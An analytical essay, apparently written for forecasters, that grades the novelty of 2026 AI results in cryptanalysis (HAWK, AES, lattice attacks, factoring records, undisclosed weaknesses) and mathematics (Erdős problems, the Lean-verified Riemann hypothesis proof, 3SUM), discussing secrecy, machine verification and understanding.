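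The HAWK result is significant because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard, but the mathematics is less remarkable. Earlier papers had identified a kind of weakness that would permit an attack, without settling whether HAWK had it, and the model answered that question with tools that specialists already knew. On the scale of novelty used here, the result is a new combination of known methods, and a good one, since the reviewers had missed it. HAWK had been under review for two years, but nobody has published how many hours the reviewers spent looking. Serious weaknesses were also found late in these competitions before AI took part. Another candidate, SIKE, could be broken on a laptop in an hour.

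The other main result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The full version with a 128-bit key has 10 rounds. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, depending on how one measures running time.

The AES result removes only about 8 to 10 bits, and the attack still needs around 2^89 operations. It also assumes that the victim will encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The result is real progress on a well-studied problem, but it is a small improvement to a line of attacks that goes back years, and it contains no radically new mathematics.

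The model worked on AES with even less help than on HAWK. In its early runs, it reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher, and a researcher had to tell it to look for new attacks. When it later proposed switching to a different cipher, the researcher told it to stay with AES and find something worth publishing, and that night urged it to look for hard results instead of easy ones. None of these messages contained a cryptographic idea. The model found its attack after about a week and a billion tokens of output, again at a cost of about $100,000. Anthropic also published the model's reasoning from the session in which the central idea appeared, which provides part of the full provenance that King asks for.

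If the researcher had accepted the model's first answer, they would have recorded that the model couldn't improve on the best attack. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of inability unless somebody has made sure the model tried.

The HAWK attack took much less work to check than the AES attack. It runs from start to finish on a small version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, about four times as long as the model took to find it.

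Anthropic then tried other ciphers. The table gives the four largest improvements it reported.

| Target | Best attack before | After Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | An attack far beyond practical reach | 200 to 800 times faster, still far beyond reach |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps | Fewer than 2^30 messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
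| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions | Practical |

The LEA and Serpent figures are preliminary. The improvement on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, was much larger than the one on AES, which has had more scrutiny than almost any other algorithm. Gains on three other targets, including the well-known hash function SHA-1, were less than tenfold.

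This is roughly what one would expect if many of the opportunities came from neglect, and existing techniques could make progress wherever someone applied them thoroughly. But AES may simply be a stronger design than LEA, which would produce the same pattern. Anthropic itself calls both of its main attacks "expected results". It also reports that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, so the ability was new even if the attacks relied mostly on known ideas.

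### CryptanalysisBench

Anthropic described its successes in detail but reported much less about the ciphers that withstood its attacks. CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark from the same month that academics built with the company, provides a fuller record. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. Its 191 tasks cover six families of cryptographic building blocks, mostly from four NIST competitions. Such competitions are a good source of tasks because researchers break many of the entries and publish their methods.

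The tasks fall into three tiers. Five models took part, including the open-weight GLM-5.2.

| Tier | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schemes with a known practical attack | Models broke 65% to 86% |
| 2 | Schemes with no known practical attack | Models broke 6 to 12 at full strength, and 24 to 61 scaled-down variants |
| 3 | Schemes in real use, at the frontier of research | No figure in the abstract |

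The Tier 1 score is the least informative about discovery because the attacks are already in the literature. It shows that the ability was widespread, though, since even the weakest of the five models broke 65% of the schemes.

Tier 2 is closer to First Proof's unpublished questions. A model cannot have memorized a practical attack that nobody has published, although its training data may include an impractical one that suggested the approach. However, specialists have little reason to keep studying a scheme after it drops out of a competition, so some of these 6 to 12 schemes may have survived only because people stopped trying to break them.

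The benchmark's creators highlight two findings that they describe as new "to the best of our knowledge". One is a design flaw that lets an attacker recover the key in an encryption scheme called SpoC. The other is an error in the published security proof of KINDI, which means that the proof doesn't establish the scheme's security, though the scheme may still be secure. Cryptographers have found design flaws and faulty proofs many times before, so both findings look like new instances of known kinds of problem.

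The same tasks will be more useful when researchers test later models on them. A program can check whether a practical attack works, and the number of tasks is fixed, so selective reporting would be an unlikely explanation for a rise in Tier 2 successes. A Tier 3 success would be an even stronger signal, but it would also be the result that researchers had the most reason to keep secret.

### The factoring records of September 2026

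The record for factoring RSA challenge numbers had stood at 250 digits since 2020. In September it rose to 260 digits and then, 16 days later, to 270. AI agents had adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. By the rough formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 270-digit number requires nearly seven times as much work as factoring a 250-digit one.

Weis's ten-day run on the 270-digit number needed the equivalent of about 1,100 graphics processors working continuously, far fewer than a large technology company has.

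The factoring records are clear cases of speed-up. Porting complicated software to new hardware takes skill, and AI made it quicker and cheaper, but the factoring method was decades old. The records came from doing the work that an attack on RSA was already estimated to need, whereas the HAWK result cut the estimated work for an attack by a factor of millions.

Anyone can apply this test to a cryptographic announcement without understanding the mathematics, provided the announcement gives the figures. The test is whether the best attack now requires less computation, or whether someone found enough computing power to carry out a known attack. A reduction in the computation required does not establish discovery, as the AES result shows, but without one there is little reason to suspect a new idea.

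### The lattice results of November 2026

Lattices are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems involving them seem hard even for quantum computers. NIST based its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on such problems. On 16 November Anthropic privately shared results about lattices with several outside cryptographers, and published them two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, to which those cryptographers belong, released *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day the results were published.

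The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems whose running time is quasi-polynomial. This means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. In the simplest case it grows roughly as

n^(log n)

With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises this quantity from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512.

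These figures show how fast the work grows, but not the total work required, because the formula leaves out gigantic factors. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the NIST standards this way. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computing and are already far out of reach. The standards also gain security by adding more components of a fixed size, while the new algorithm's advantage appears as each component gets larger.

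The new algorithm does not improve on the best known attack against the standards as they exist, but it is a major improvement against ever larger versions of the underlying problems. Someone counting broken systems would have recorded nothing in November, even though this result is probably more novel than the HAWK attack. Changing how fast the difficulty grows differs in kind from halving an exponent, and it may well have needed a new method. However, CIRG did not assess how original the technique was or how much of the work the model did alone.

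Other specialists agreed that the standards were safe for now. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concluded that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) wrote on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and considers whether the improvements will make practical systems cheaper to break a key question. Forecasters can therefore track its cost estimate. If later papers lower it quickly, the standards could be at risk well before anyone can attack them.

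Anthropic also reported that it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on systems that use lattices without special structure. Other results in the collection strengthened the theory behind those unstructured systems. CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure.

A failed search is more informative the harder the model searched, as the early AES runs showed. CIRG therefore urges AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. This would provide much of the missing data on total attempts, which is needed to calculate how often AI attacks succeed.

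### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December, the US government bodies responsible for national cyber policy (ONCD), codebreaking (NSA) and the security of civilian infrastructure (CISA) confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They assessed that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA was more urgent in a separate press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). It told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once, and described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a "significant threat".

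Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed, also confirmed the news. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that the discoveries came from researchers at each company, who had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are flaws in the underlying mathematics rather than coding errors. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

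Outsiders therefore know that the weaknesses are real and mathematical, and that they affect systems in use. Almost everything else a forecaster would want to know is secret. Outsiders can't compare the new attacks with the best published ones, because the target and the amount of work saved are secret. They also can't tell whether the methods were new, because finding a mathematical weakness doesn't always take new methods. HAWK's weakness was also mathematical, and the model found it with familiar tools.

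The human contribution is also unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI credit their researchers with finding the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". That wording could describe either a model that worked alone for a week or a team of experts who used a model as an assistant. The companies have not disclosed how many schemes they tested before they found a weakness.

Because both succeeded, a single lucky attempt is a less likely explanation. Outsiders would learn more if they knew whether both had found the same weakness. If so, any model at that level, including those of other developers, may have been able to find it fairly easily. Different weaknesses would suggest that there are more to find.

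Even Whitehouse's word "new" is open to doubt, because AI could rediscover something that codebreakers already know, as Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did with RSA in 1977. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had devised essentially the same system in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until 1997. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did.

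The companies' response is better evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". But a dangerous attack would prompt the same response whether it used an ingenious new method or applied an old one in a routine way.

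### How secrecy distorts the record

The strongest signs of AI discovery in cryptography may be the least public. A company has good reason to publish attacks that harm nobody and withhold harmful ones, whereas in pure mathematics it has every reason to announce its best result. The results that Anthropic published in July and November did not break any system in use. The December discoveries did affect such systems, and they were disclosed without details.

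Tao worried about a selection bias in which unpublished failures make AI look better than it is. Unpublished successes have the opposite effect. Cryptography has both problems, and no outsider can tell which is larger.

Secrecy also makes a lack of published discoveries weaker evidence that AI isn't making them. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a forecaster puts a 20% chance on AI having begun to make important cryptographic discoveries. If it has, there is a 90% chance of a striking result within six months, and if it hasn't, there will be none. If companies publish everything, six months without a striking result should lower the forecaster's estimate to about 2%. If they withhold four out of five results, the chance that the public sees one falls to 18%, and six months without one should lower the estimate only to 17%.

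AI companies may soon publish less about cryptography. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. According to the account of that report in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. Yet Anthropic's lattice results came out on 30 November. Papers can keep appearing after research has slowed, and can become scarce while the models are still improving, so the rate of publication is now a poor guide to what AI can do.

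*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA is also considering permanent rules, which could require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Another proposal would limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses with AI, which would make it harder for independent researchers to repeat the companies' experiments.

The loss of specialist opinion may matter even more, because the best evidence that a method is new is the judgement of people who know the old ones, such as Moshkovitz on the Unique Games proof. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the December discoveries are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Academic cryptographers without access have mostly said nothing, and everyone else has only fragments of information to interpret.

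In hindsight, the July results look like a useful warning. Anthropic wrote then that it would be prudent to plan for when a model found weaknesses in systems that people relied on, and the public learned of such weaknesses about four months later. But it is unclear how much warning the results gave, because the companies have said only that they made their discoveries "in recent months". If a model made the first discovery in August, anyone who took HAWK as a signal had a few weeks to act.

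Forecasters can still watch what insiders do. According to Soghoian, NIST will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the older standards. A sharp change in that timetable would suggest that officials expect attacks on those standards to become practical sooner than they had thought. The signal would be ambiguous, because NIST is also responding to progress in quantum computers, and it would come months after the discoveries. But it could still give a bank or hospital that has not yet replaced its encryption time to act.

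## AI solutions to open problems in mathematics

Secrecy distorts the record of AI results less in pure mathematics than in cryptography, because anyone can download the proofs and a computer can check many of them. But companies rarely announce how many problems their models failed to solve, and a correct proof of a famous theorem can use only existing ideas.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The best-documented count of open problems attempted by AI, which is needed to calculate a success rate, comes from a Google study of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,179 of them, solved and unsolved. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 700 that the site then marked as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

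The agent, Aletheia, checked its own work and put forward 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to mark. Of the other 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 correctly answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, mostly because Aletheia had interpreted a technical term differently than he intended. (Erdős himself had misstated problem 75.) Only 13 answers dealt with the intended problem, and the researchers sorted them into four categories.

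| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Found the first known answer to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution, but people then found another in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Found that someone had already published a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

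The researchers count the four problems in the first two rows as seemingly new. That is 0.6% of the 700 that Aletheia attempted.

The number of solutions counted as new kept falling as people searched the literature. At one stage the team had counted nine. An earlier version of the paper listed five new solutions and eight known ones, while the version of 5 February 2026 lists four and nine, because the solution to problem 935 was found to be a rediscovery. Five of the original nine had therefore been wrongly labelled as new, though none of the reductions came from a mathematical mistake. The team warns that more may turn out to be already known.

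Some of the precedents were hard to find. Two mathematicians had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without noticing that it was an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the olympiad. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs to make sure that it had not copied the four rediscovered solutions, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

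In the team's view, none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of student exercises. The solution to Problem 652 followed immediately from published results. The best solution was to Problem 1051, where Aletheia applied a classical criterion in a way that did not seem to follow any earlier human argument. People later worked with AI to extend that solution into a paper.

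On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one, so an open problem may never have received serious effort. Terence Tao, who set up a public record of AI's work on the Erdős problems, cautions that they range from extremely difficult questions to many that hardly anyone has explored. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up work, since the right expert could have solved these problems quickly, but only weak evidence that it can make discoveries.

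### Problems that people had tried

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 after Liam Price, an amateur, gave it the question. Specialists had worked on the problem, so obscurity does not explain why it had stayed open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9, and the sum of 1/(a ln a) over every member a. In the 1960s Erdős and two colleagues asked whether this sum can exceed 1 by more than a negligible amount when every member is large. GPT-5.4 Pro proved that it cannot.

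Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at problem 1196 had collectively taken a slightly wrong turn at the first step. The model started with a formula that was familiar in neighbouring parts of number theory but that nobody had applied to this question, so the proof is a new combination of known methods. Price supplied no mathematical idea, but the proof was badly written and specialists had to work out what it contained.

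The refutation of the unit distance conjecture in May was probably of the same grade, but it mattered much more. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With a well-chosen square grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, so that for any positive δ, however small, the number is smaller than n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit for a fixed δ.

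The model replaced the square grid with structures from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Much of that theory was decades old, but it had no obvious connection with dots on a page. Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the argument and wrote their own account of it. Daniel Litt was excited because he found the result very interesting, but such a result can come from old tools.

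In July, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that move points using only polynomials. Roughly, it states that if such a rule changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial rule can always reverse it. Others verified the answer overnight, which is strong evidence that it is right. The quick verification doesn't help much in judging how original the discovery was, because a result that takes one night to check may have needed a very unusual idea to find.

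A result's fame is also a poor guide to its novelty. In September, Tao (2026) described a proof that the equations for several kinds of fluid can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster produced the proof with significant help from AI. Tao called it remarkable but explained that it extended an approach developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They had built solutions by adding small, rapidly varying corrections one after another, so that the slower parts of the flow amplified the faster ones. Earlier versions of the approach had needed a rougher force.

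By November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had removed the outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) noted that their proof for the Navier–Stokes equations followed one of the expected paths. They computed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. By Tao's description, the proofs combine known methods in new ways, although the questions were among the most famous in mathematics.

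### The autumn results and the elliptic-curve records

On 5 October Alman and Vassilevska Williams released *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. Standard methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had widely assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

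The practical saving is negligible. Ignoring constant factors, a list of a million numbers needs about 1% less work, and halving the work would require a list of 2^1250 numbers. But earlier algorithms had saved only factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Researchers had also used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer support that conclusion. Known techniques had failed for decades to produce an exponent below 2, so a new method seems likely, though the exponent alone doesn't prove it.

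The grade of the Unique Games proof, which OpenAI released the next day, is better supported because a specialist, Dana Moshkovitz, identified what was new in it, a code unlike either of the constructions she knew. Human help with the batch seems to have been slight. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman cites OpenAI's figure of three hours of model time per result on average. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Quanta Magazine reported that most of the results came from a single prompt.

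OpenAI's way of publishing makes the other results in the batch harder to grade. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and complains that OpenAI didn't attribute ideas properly. Specialists in dozens of fields therefore have to separate the new steps from the old themselves, in hundreds of papers.

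The latest result is too recent to grade. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but only with a crease somewhere. The proof assistant Lean has verified the main result. Mathematicians have known of exotic spheres in seven dimensions since 1956, so these are new examples of a known kind of object, but the model may have needed a new method to construct them.

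By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) traces the technique behind the same autumn's elliptic-curve records to Noam Elkies's work in 2006. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 17, and its rank is the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate nearly all the others. Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record did not reach 29 until 2024. AI-assisted searches raised it to 32 between August and November 2026.

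One increase in the record rank of elliptic curves took 18 years and the next three took a few months, so a chart of the records shows a sharp break in the trend. But the new curves are examples of a known kind, and finding them was faster routine work rather than a new discovery. A chart of the time needed to solve 3SUM would show almost no change in October, even though AI probably found a new method then. Whether the rank has a limit is still an open question. If there is no limit, longer searches with the same technique can't prove it, because each search yields only one more curve.

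### What a machine check settles

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. But the phrase "checked in Lean" can suggest that more was verified than actually was.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London lists four questions to ask about Lean code written by an AI: whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean itself. The last question matters because Lean had recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through.

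About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's finding that, for around 38 of 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw Lean files beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

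Even a perfect check of a solution's correctness does not show that the solution is new. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have helped with their main difficulties, such as discovering that a solution had already been published.

The written and computer-checked proofs of a result can be different arguments. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a specialist who reads the written proof to see what is new is studying an argument the computer did not check.

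In September the weblog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians had begun using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way that others could follow. Forecasters can now learn within a day that a result is true, but they may have to wait months for evidence about its novelty.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case of this delay. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that its error never grows much faster than the square root of x. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. A written version had run to more than 250,000 pages.

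*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they never accept an incorrect proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks in which all 175,187 files compiled and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

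The result was certainly true and new, but nobody could tell how it worked. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results of that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. A few days later, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a compact version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein found that the compact version proves the same theorems and passes all the checks. More than 99% of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, so the length of a machine-written proof is very poor evidence of how much thought it contains.

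Readers worked out the general route quickly. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three stages. The first deals with certain running totals over the prime numbers, after subtracting their expected size. It shows that a combination of these totals stays below roughly the square root of x, or more exactly below

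x^(1/2 + 9ε)

for any small positive ε, throughout a range of x from some number Y up to Y^(3/2). There are such ranges arbitrarily far along the number line. In the second stage, one supposes that the hypothesis fails in a particular way, which would force the total above this limit in a late enough range. Since it stays below the limit, that kind of failure is impossible. The third stage uses a known symmetry to rule out the only other kind.

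The second and third stages are well understood, so the difficulty is all in the first. It chains together about √x theta lifts, which are a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. When x is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts. The approach derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's argument depends on repeated roots, which one can detect by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the chain of theta lifts fills that role.

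Alpöge worked with Claude for months, chose the two ideas to combine and found the setting in which to combine them. He credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain, and says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The crucial stage evidently contains ideas from both, but outsiders can't divide the credit more precisely from published records.

Several people have tried to write the argument out for human readers. Rubinstein directed AI models in writing a 265-page draft, which reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements without proving any of them outright. McBurnett lists a later 45-page outline, also by Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that specifies which steps it accepts without proving. None of these is a complete proof that a person could check by hand. Still, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne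 on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne explain the proof.

For now, "probably a new method" seems a fair grade for the argument. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like a new combination on an enormous scale. But there is already some evidence that others can apply the argument to further problems, as they could with a new method. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended it to versions of the hypothesis for whole families of other number systems, though this result is still conditional on three published theorems. These problems are close relatives of the original, so a better test will be whether the chain of theta lifts proves useful for something that isn't a Riemann hypothesis.

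### Proof without understanding

Some critics deny that AI has solved these problems. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could construct a very complicated one without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution has to be both.

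De Toffoli and Duede made this argument about Navier–Stokes in September, and they make the same case against the Riemann proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. There they add that proof is special because, in principle, anyone can check it without trusting anybody else. Few people could check 17 million lines that way. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but admits this is basically an appeal to authority.

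An AI solution could also leave a field worse off if people lose the motive to work on the problem and learn nothing from the solution. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) wrote that the problem had little direct importance for applications such as weather forecasting, where engineers already know what their simulations can and can't do. Mathematicians valued it mainly because working on it might move the field forward. Tao feared an AI solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

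The main reply is that understanding can come later. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao said that the most valuable part of the process comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". First proofs by people are often ugly too. For the Riemann hypothesis, readers had an outline of the argument almost at once and a far shorter version within a week, and AI also did much of the explaining. Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years, and it may, but the early progress shows that the proof isn't impenetrable.

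De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that intelligibility without logic has its own dangers. For example, on the same day as Alpöge's proof, which was correct but which nobody could read, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read Masullo's proof, and one expert had been doing so for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the proof failed because the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

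De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than a certificate, and in late November the certificate was most of what they had. But their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, and it doesn't show that the AI found nothing new. A forecaster has to care about abilities that work even if nobody understands them. For example, a model that finds a weakness in a cipher has still found it, even if nobody can follow how. However, if specialists can't understand a method, they can't judge whether it is new.

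### Concepts and questions

De Toffoli and Duede also object to treating mathematics as just problem solving, since mathematicians invent concepts and ask questions too. People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. McBurnett quotes Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, repeating an old saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures, and "the greatest mathematicians write definitions".

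Computers can easily produce new definitions and conjectures, but it is very hard to tell which will be fruitful because, according to Tao, that depends on what other people later do with them. A conjecture can be very fruitful even if it is false. Researchers used the false assumption that 3SUM needs about n² steps to show how dozens of apparently unrelated problems were connected. Checking in Lean whether a conjecture is true therefore doesn't establish whether it was worth proposing.

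AI has produced some candidates for new concepts. The code in the Unique Games proof is a new mathematical object, and the long chain of theta lifts may be one too. But AI built each one to finish a particular proof. People will decide whether to study it for its own sake, just as people noticed the cubes in AlphaEvolve's program in 2025. The Unique Games code will begin to look like a new concept if later papers use it for purposes unrelated to that conjecture.

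Alpöge's remarks suggest that the Riemann proof may lack a key idea. McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks mathematicians still don't have the right concepts for the subject, and that he takes real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, the 17-million-line proof used technical strength to make up for a missing idea. Someone who found that idea might prove the theorem in a few pages, which would be a greater discovery than the first proof.

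Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more hopeful. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July.) In an essay that McBurnett cites, they expect AI to help people ask better questions "by enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". This is plausible, because a proof often suggests further questions and there are now hundreds of new proofs, but people would still be choosing the questions.

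AI wrote most of the definitions in these Lean files, and their reuse could be an early signal. If Mathlib's maintainers adopt some of them and later projects on other subjects rely on them, outsiders could count the uses within months instead of waiting years for citations. Uses by people or by other companies' models would be more convincing than uses by the same AI, which may simply tend to repeat its own definitions.

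### When AI reached each grade

The dates below are for systems built on language models, and they mark when the work was done or announced. A company may have had an unpublished result earlier.

| Grade of novelty | First clear case | Date | How secure the grade is |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known kind | FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, finds 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line | December 2023 | Secure; the previous record was 496 |
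| New combination of known methods | Aletheia solves Erdős problem 1051; the unit distance refutation is the first of major importance | December 2025; May 2026 | Fairly secure, unless someone finds an older solution to 1051 |
| New method | The Unique Games proof, and perhaps the 3SUM algorithm a day earlier | October 2026 | Provisional; it rests mainly on one specialist's first reading |
| New concept or question | None by early December 2026 | – | A candidate may already exist without anyone having recognised it |

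The entry in the second row depends on how much human help one allows. Ernest Ryu's October 2025 proof with ChatGPT would come first if a person were allowed to sort the useful steps from the errors. Requiring the AI to work alone makes the date about two months later, a small difference compared with the two years between the first and second rows.

The second and third rows are only ten months apart, but that interval might be misleading, because the lower grades are easier to confirm and the October verdict could still change. If specialists decide that the Unique Games code is essentially an older idea in a different form, the Riemann proof would be the next candidate, and the date would move by only six or seven weeks. The empty last row is weak evidence that no AI has invented a fruitful concept, because mathematicians usually take years to recognize one. Even if an AI had invented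 one in October, they would probably not know it yet.

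## Evidence from the laboratory sciences and AI research

A computer can often check an AI's mathematical proof overnight, but testing an AI's hypothesis in biology requires an experiment. This can take months and cost thousands of dollars, as Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*. Even then, the result is seldom a clear yes or no, since a drug that works on cells in a dish may do nothing for patients.

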